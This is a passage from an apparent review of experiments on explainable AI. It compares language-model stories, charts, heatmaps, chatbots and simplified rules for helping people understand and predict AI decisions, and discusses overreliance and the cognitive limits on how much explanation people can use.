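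Some stories convince people even when they aren't based on any evidence about how the AI works. Martens and colleagues showed 82 people pictures that an image classifier had got wrong and asked them to explain each mistake. People compared their own explanation with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 had information about which part of the picture had affected the classifier's answer, people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own about 75% of the time. Without that information, the figure was still 67%.

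*From XAI to Stories* (2026) evaluated 660 explanations written by language models. Giving the models SHAP values or similar data improved only the explanations' scores for relevance to experts, and only slightly. Language models also scored the explanations, so the result may not hold for human readers.

Automatic checks can catch some of these problems. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second language model extracts the facts from a story so that researchers can compare them with the SHAP values. The assumptions that join the facts together are harder to check. For example, one of Martens's stories suggests that a student's poor health could be affecting their concentration. That is plausible, but SHAP values contain no information about concentration.

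### An experiment in which people liked what helped them

Martens and colleagues also tested understanding. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and to answer questions about an AI's loan decisions, four with a story and four with a SHAP chart.

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Say how changing two attributes would affect the decision | 65% | 49% |
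| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |

The differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant. Most people also preferred the stories, 79% for ease and 72% for speed, although they took about 11% longer on average with them.

The 50-point gain on the first task probably exaggerates the benefit of stories. The researchers told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so story readers could look for the option that resembled it, while chart readers had to work out a summary themselves. The 16-point gain on the second task is better evidence of understanding. But most people are unfamiliar with SHAP charts, so stories might have less of an advantage over a tree or a short rule list.

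### When the favourite format does worse

People rated simplified text about a self-driving car as more useful than a tree, but predicted the car's moves better from the tree. *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), by Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert, compared explanations for lay and expert readers. Lay readers preferred the visual explanations but understood the text better, and a hybrid of the two improved their understanding compared with the visual version alone. So people don't always prefer text, and a designer can't correct for preference by always choosing the less popular format.

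Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students. Each looked at 80 chest X-rays and judged whether a finding suggested by an AI was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Its advice came with no explanation, a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, a short written explanation, or both. Afterwards the participants ranked the four versions.

| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Seconds per X-ray |
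|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| None | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 39.6 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw both text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heatmap. People tended to agree with the AI more when its answer came with text, which helped them when the AI was right but its explanation was poor.

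The same classifier produced all the advice, but participants believed they were using four different AIs and judged the one with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate on average than the one with text. Their opinion of the explanation evidently affected their opinion of the AI. The experiment doesn't isolate format, though, because a heatmap shows only where to look, while the text could also describe what was there.

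In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that people relied more on the AI without making better decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and an AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

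None of the explanation styles had a detectable effect on accuracy, and confidence didn't become a noticeably better guide to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation. In an exploratory analysis, much of this extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong.

This experiment measured the effect of adding prose to a prediction, so it can't show whether a chart or rule list would have done better. It may also understate the problem of skimming, because the researchers made the text appear word by word, partly so that people would read it. Readers normally see a whole paragraph at once and can skip to the end.

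### Does it help to ask questions?

*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of explaining an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. All 30 participants saw the same flowchart. Ten read added comments, ten heard a researcher explain each part and could ask questions throughout, and ten clicked buttons to reveal written descriptions. All participants then estimated several jobseekers' chances and explained in their own words how the algorithm would treat a case.

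In the study by Schmude and colleagues, the group with written comments had the most trouble understanding, and several of its members mentioned the amount of text. Only one of the 20 people in the other groups would have preferred text. The researchers contrast this with Szymanski's study, in which people disliked text but did better with it.

However, the researchers judged understanding from what people said and didn't score it objectively. People in the dialogue group spoke more, which gave the researchers more chances to find signs of understanding. The interactive version also used written descriptions, so people may have had difficulty because they saw too much text at once. And the dialogue was with a person, who may explain things quite differently from a chatbot.

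*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested chatbots with 306 people. Each person made ten loan decisions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. Another used a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts and the path through a decision tree. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed questions, and one of these groups was also prompted to re-examine their own reasons. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4.

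| Explanation | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer when the AI disagreed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 min |
| Fixed questions | 67% | 23% | 52 min |
| Fixed questions with prompts to re-examine reasons | 64% | 26% | 45 min |
| Free conversation with GPT-4 | 63% | 11% | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer, so overreliance isn't unique to prose. But people who talked freely with GPT-4 gave up correct answers significantly more often than people with the dashboard, even though they spent nearly twice as long on the study.

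According to the paper's abstract, the chatbots led to better understanding, but the statistical tests showed no significant gain over the dashboard. On the objective measure, the GPT-4 group did worse than all the other groups with explanations. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how clear, complete, coherent or useful they rated the explanations.

That objective measure is imperfect. The researchers asked people which three attributes had most influenced their own decision and compared the answers with the AI's SHAP ranking, so someone who understood the AI but disagreed with it would score badly. They also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up to their preregistered experiment. The overreliance figures are a little uncertain too, because the AI was wrong on three cases in ten and each person therefore had few chances to resist a wrong answer.

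### Does the gap widen as the content gets harder?

None of these experiments tested whether the gap between how much people like an explanation and how well they understand it grows with the amount of logic. That would require the same people to rate and use explanations of small, medium and large policies. Martens and colleagues varied the question, and Kayser and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were, but neither team varied the amount of logic in a controlled way.

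*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), provides evidence only on readers' ratings. They showed 128 people seven kinds of chart with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with 63 people and the older GPT-4o found gains at least as large.

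The researchers didn't test whether people understood more with text. People spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart, or they skimmed the text. The text also contained reassuring information that wasn't in the charts. For example, the text about inspecting circuit boards cited a study in which heatmaps raised the detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't help anyone read the heatmap.

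The gain in rated understanding was smallest (0.19 points) for the chart that people felt they understood best and largest (0.53 points) for the circuit boards. But the variation across the seven charts wasn't statistically significant, and a chart that people already rate highly has less room for improvement.

When the prose is a summary, the gap between how highly readers rate it and how well it helps them may widen as the policy grows. Suppose a short text correctly describes four branches of a policy, and readers apply it perfectly but have to guess between two actions in every other case. If the policy has eight equally common branches, they will be right 75% of the time. If it has 64, they will be right 53% of the time. The text is equally short and pleasant to read in both cases, so its ratings might barely change.

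A good summary would cover the most common cases, so readers might still predict everyday decisions accurately, but someone validating the policy would miss the rare branches. Complete prose gets longer as the policy grows, and readers may come to like it less as they understand less, so the gap between preference and understanding could stay the same or even shrink.

### Why preference still matters

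A less effective format can do more good overall if more people read it. As an invented example, suppose 90% of people answer correctly after reading a tree and 80% after reading a paragraph, while those who skip the explanation guess and are right half the time. If 50% of people read the tree and 90% read the paragraph, overall accuracy will be 70% with the tree and 77% with the paragraph.

Experiments rarely measure whether people would choose to read an explanation, because participants have agreed to take part and often have to look at it. He and colleagues required people with an explanation interface to view at least two explanations for each loan before continuing, so the results can't show how many would have done so by choice. In the taxi experiment, people could stop when they liked, and they gave up on many of the longer text explanations.

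Designers can sometimes choose a format that readers both like and perform well with. In the X-ray experiment, 40% of participants ranked the combination of text and heatmap first, about the same as the 39% who chose text alone. The combination took almost no extra time and left people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

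## When is a correct explanation worse than none, and what helps instead?

In the X-ray and loan experiments, explanations did harm mainly by persuading people to accept an AI's mistakes. But even an entirely correct explanation can make people worse at a task. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect with a board game and proposes a theory of when it happens.

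### The cognitive window

They define the *explanatory effect* as the accuracy of people who studied examples with an explanation, minus the accuracy of similar people who studied only the examples. Suppose people who learn from examples alone get 60% of new questions right. An explanation that raises this to 70% has an effect of +10 points and is beneficial, while one that lowers it to 50% has an effect of −10 points and is harmful. Both groups answer from memory.

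The theory sets two limits on a useful explanation, and the *cognitive window* is the range between them:

- **Size:** people have to be able to learn the explanation. If it is too big, its effect is negative.
- **Effort:** using the explanation has to take less mental work than solving the problem directly. If it doesn't, the effect is zero or negative.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) set out the mathematics of both limits in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. They treat learning as a search through all the sets of rules a learner could form. A set of *n* rules, built from *p* concepts and *m* templates with at most *j* conditions each, has *m*^*n* × *p*^((1+*j*)*n*) possible forms. With eight concepts and two templates with two conditions each, a single rule has 2 × 8³ = 1,024 possible forms, and a set of three rules has about a billion.

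An explanation with too many rules to learn can do harm because people may pick up only some of them and act on an incomplete strategy, rather than ignore the explanation.

The researchers measure effort by counting the symbols a person must keep track of while following the rules. In one example, starting to merge the numbers 1 and 0 into an ordered list requires keeping track of 60 symbols. That is far more than the three to five chunks people can hold in working memory, so the count is useful only for comparing one method with another.

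The size limit is hard to test because it differs between groups of people and nobody knows it in advance. If an explanation does harm, a researcher can always conclude it was too big, which is the kind of reasoning de Jong criticised in cognitive load theory. The effort limit is easier to test because a researcher can calculate both amounts of effort before the experiment.

### How one concept replaces several moves

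The board game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Suppose it is X's turn in this position:

```
X | O | .
O | . | .
X | . | .
```

A *pair* is a line with two of one player's marks and an empty third square. If X takes the centre, X has a pair on each diagonal. O has no pairs, so O can't win on the next turn. O can block only one of X's pairs, so X wins by completing the other.

A player who doesn't know about pairs has to look ahead through up to 60 sequences, because X has five possible moves, O has four replies to each, and X has three answers to each reply. A player who knows about pairs only has to picture the board after each of the five moves and look for a board where X has two pairs and O has none.

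The concept also helps earlier in the game, but the rule gets longer. Suppose X has only the top-left square and O has only the top-middle one. X can force a win in three moves by taking the bottom-left square, which makes a pair. O has to block it, which leads to the position above. To use this strategy, a player has to find a move that makes one pair and lets X make two more after O blocks. Looking ahead instead would mean considering up to 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520 sequences, so the rule could save a lot of work, but only for someone who manages to learn it.

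In the disguised version of noughts and crosses, players won by taking three territories on the same island or three with the same resource. These combinations exactly match the original game's winning lines. According to Ai's slides for *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, the disguise was meant to stop people from scoring so well that an explanation couldn't help them.

A computer program learned a winning strategy that used pairs. The researchers translated its rules into English and added pictures that contrasted the results of good and bad moves. One group of 29 people studied examples with these explanations, and another group of 29 studied the examples alone.

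| Position | Effect of the explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | none detected | |
| Win in two moves | beneficial | 0.028 |
| Win in three moves | harmful | 0.005 |

The cognitive window fits this pattern. Anyone can see a win in one move, so an explanation saves no effort. For a win in two moves, the rule about pairs is short and saves a lot of looking ahead. For a win in three, the rule was apparently too long to learn in the time people had.

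The harm is better supported than the benefit. A standard correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful result remains significant. The researchers found no consistent effect when people played ordinary noughts and crosses, and a small trial with students was inconclusive.

People also had to play without the explanation in front of them. A reader who can look at the rules doesn't have to learn them, so the size limit should matter less. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants, for example, used decision trees more accurately when they could see the trees. This kind of harm is therefore more likely for an operator who studies a policy in training than for an auditor who can look at it while working.

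The effort limit still applies when people have the page in view, because they have to read whatever is on it. In experiments by Chandler and Sweller, extra explanation that seemed useful but wasn't essential, such as a commentary on a diagram, could harm learning even in the right place on the page.

### Explanations that AI judges liked

The explanations in the board game experiment used templates that experts wrote by hand, and each new subject needs new ones. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried using language models instead, to teach people *active learning*, the strategy of choosing the test that will reveal the most.

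Suppose one of eight gates in a circuit is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A test that divides them four and four always leaves four suspects, while a test that separates one gate from the other seven usually leaves seven. The even split provides 1 bit of information, and the uneven one provides about 0.54 bits on average. Participants scored points according to how informative their chosen test was, with a full point for the best test available.

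A learning program produced short logic programs that carried out this strategy. Two language models described the code in English, and a third turned their descriptions into an explanation. Three language models then scored these explanations higher than the handwritten templates from earlier experiments, including those for the board game.

High scores didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct. The researchers checked the top quarter by hand and found that, for one of the three lessons, some high-scoring explanations ignored how the circuit was connected. They gave participants only explanations without such mistakes.

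The analysis covered 144 people, all of whom practised with feedback. Of these, 62 also read explanations by language models, 42 read concise explanations by experts, and 40 read none. All three groups then solved problems about circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. Their scores didn't differ significantly on any of the three types of problem.

The researchers also looked separately at the 56 people who had done better on their first problem. On the circuit problems, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those given the language models' explanations or none. The language models' explanations were no better than none. This analysis was exploratory and had few people in each group, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a reliable result.

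The researchers suspect that the language models' explanations were too long for the task. That is plausible, but the two sets of explanations also differed in structure and wording. The judges probably preferred more elaborate text because their instructions told them to consider depth, creativity and level of detail. They might have chosen differently if the researchers had asked for the shortest explanation that would let someone solve a new problem. The models that wrote and judged the text included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are well behind today's best, so newer models may write better explanations.

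### Predicting an algorithm from a familiar concept

Neither a new layout nor drawing examples clearly helped people check specifications. Another option is to choose behaviour that people can already put into words. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*. They argue that people can predict an algorithm if it meets three conditions:

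- **Available:** the concept it follows comes to mind easily in that setting.
- **Compact:** people think of the concept as one idea, or one chunk.
- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

The researchers recruited 1,250 people in the US and assigned each of them one of 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw a feed of political posts, some of which the algorithm had ranked very high and others very low. They got no explanation. They practised predicting which of two posts would rank higher, with feedback, and then did the same with new posts and no feedback.

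People were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. The groups didn't overlap. The least predictable algorithm that met the conditions scored 79.6%, and the most predictable one that didn't scored 61.6%. These are some of the algorithms:

| How the algorithm ranks posts | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Most likes first | none |
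| Best writing first, as judged by GPT-4o | none |
| Most first-person pronouns first | available |
| Best or worst writing first, depending on whether the post has more likes than average | compact |
| Most likes first, with random noise added to the counts | aligned |

The amount of logic in an algorithm is a poor guide to how predictable it is. GPT-4o's calculations are too complex to follow as a tree, table or formula, yet people could predict its rankings because they have similar ideas of good writing. Counting pronouns takes a few lines of code, but few people thought of it.

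Participants also described how they thought their algorithm worked. Those whose description matched the algorithm completely were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. Only 133 people gave a description that matched well or completely, and 125 of them had an algorithm that met all three conditions. So most people who failed hadn't found the rule, and those who found it rarely had trouble applying it.

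This suggests that a very short explanation would sometimes be enough. Someone who reads "posts with the most first-person pronouns come first" can count the pronouns. Popowski and colleagues suggest that pointing people towards a concept can make it more available to them, but their experiment didn't test explanations. A one-sentence explanation wouldn't help much with random noise, and readers would still need two steps to apply the algorithm that sometimes reverses its ranking.

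Some participants made good predictions for the wrong reasons. Two who had the pronoun algorithm got near-perfect scores by ranking posts lower if they were 15 to 17 days old. About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their description of the algorithm had little or nothing to do with how it worked. They would do badly on posts where their reasoning no longer happened to give the same answer as the algorithm.

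Part of the theory is close to true by definition, because anyone who knows which concept an algorithm follows and applies it in the same way will predict correctly. The more informative finding is that people could discover the concept from examples, but rarely did when it was unfamiliar or had several parts. The researchers classified the algorithms themselves, though they registered their plan in advance, and they admit that some of the failing ones were contrived. The 85% figure is probably too optimistic for close calls, because the comparisons were between posts with very different ranks.

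A familiar concept conveys a model's general tendency but not its exceptions. People may predict most of GPT-4o's rankings without knowing which well-written posts it wrongly puts at the bottom. Popowski and colleagues point out that finding errors often requires knowing how an algorithm works inside, so their results don't show that people could validate the algorithm.

Sticking to one concept can also limit what the system does. A platform that wants to balance writing quality, recency and advertising income would have to drop some of those aims to keep its algorithm compact. The rule that a warehouse robot "gives way to people" is easy to understand, but workers may disagree about how close a person has to be before the robot should stop.

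### When is a new concept worth learning?

If no familiar concept fits, a designer can invent one, as with pairs in the board game. This shortens the rules but gives readers something extra to learn. At the rates Lage and colleagues measured, a new concept has to remove five or six lines before it saves readers any time, though the concept would presumably slow readers less with practice.

By this standard, it isn't worth defining "free" as "no person is near and the battery is not low" in the robot's four-line policy. The word "odd" is clearly worth using for the sensor alarm, because it replaces hundreds of rules and most readers already know it.

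Defining a concept doesn't remove any logic, but its name can mislead. A technician might assume that a "free" robot is one that isn't carrying a load, and they are unlikely to look up a word they think they know.

### Does it help to teach the parts first?

A designer can also teach a concept in its own lesson before a harder one that uses it. Ai, Langer and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study by teaching people to merge two ordered lists and to sort a jumbled one. Their learning program needs five rules for sorting if it starts from scratch, but only three once it has learned merging. By a simplified version of their formula, that cuts the number of possibilities from 6⁵ = 7,776 to 8³ = 512, even though the program has more concepts to choose from.

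Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned merging first and others learned sorting first. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 who scored close to average on a reasoning test. Those who learned merging first did significantly better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001).

Some of them seem to have reused what they had learned. During training, two of the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations sorted at least one list in a way that resembled merge sort, a standard method built on merging. In the final test, nine did.

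However, everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had learned merging since practising it. The first group's fresher memory of sorting could explain some or all of the difference. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out.

Half of the participants also saw explanations of merging, but their scores did not differ significantly on either task. The researchers had predicted this for merging because the explained rules took no less effort than working it out directly. But with about 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the result only weakly supports the effort limit.

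A designer could also teach the elements in isolation before their interactions, a method that Sweller and colleagues tested. For the robot, the first lesson could cover four separate facts, that it stops for people, charges when its battery is low, delivers loads and fetches new ones. The second lesson would explain which takes priority when several apply.

The lessons together cover all the logic, but what people learn in the first one is partly false. If a person is in the way, the robot doesn't charge even when its battery is low. A technician who missed the second lesson might expect it to drive towards the charger while someone is standing in front of it.

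Chandler and Sweller found that keeping related material together mattered when learners couldn't understand the parts alone. This suggests that unrelated rules can safely be split into separate lessons. Rules that override each other are much harder to split, but they are also the ones readers most need help with.

Lessons also take time, so they are better suited to people who will work with a policy for years than to people who need a single decision explained.

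### How much can a designer leave out?

When there is no time for lessons, the designer can cut the explanation down. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to do this for models explained by a set of graphs, each showing how the prediction changes as one attribute increases.

They measure the load of a curve by its number of *visual chunks*, which is the number of turning points plus one. Suppose a graph shows how long the warehouse robot's deliveries take at different times of day. If the line rises through the morning, falls at lunchtime and rises again in the afternoon, it has two turning points and therefore three chunks. There are three ways to simplify it:

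| Change | What the reader sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth the curve | one gentle rise, or one chunk | the dip at lunchtime |
| Straighten it | a single bar for the average trend | all the bends |
| Remove it | nothing | any effect of the time of day |

The total load is the number of chunks in all the curves, plus a weighted count of the straight lines and bars. The researchers set the weights from how long people took to read and memorise each kind of chart. A computer can then search for explanations that keep the load low while losing as little accuracy as possible.

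In a study with 398 people, Abdul and colleagues found that some simplified explanations reduced mental load without reducing accuracy, compared with showing every curve in full. Others were more accurate than a simple bar chart without adding load. So some of the wiggles in a full set of graphs seem safe to remove, but trimming beyond that reduces accuracy. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the study also tested how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases.

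The count of chunks leaves out the effort of finding the right graph. Searching took a lot of effort in many of the experiments on diagrams and rules, so the count probably underestimates how hard a long explanation is to use.

Shortening an explanation can improve people's predictions of a system even when it makes the explanation less faithful. Suppose readers correctly apply a complete explanation of a yes-or-no decision 75% of the time, and a shorter version 90% of the time. If the shorter version agrees with the system in only 90% of cases, and the two kinds of error are independent, its readers will still predict the system correctly about 82% of the time.

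For validation, it matters which 10% of cases the short version gets wrong. If the robot is near people in some of those cases, a reviewer could approve a dangerous policy even after understanding the explanation perfectly. When the short and full versions are both explicit rules, a computer can often list the situations where they disagree, and the reviewer can start with the ones that involve people.
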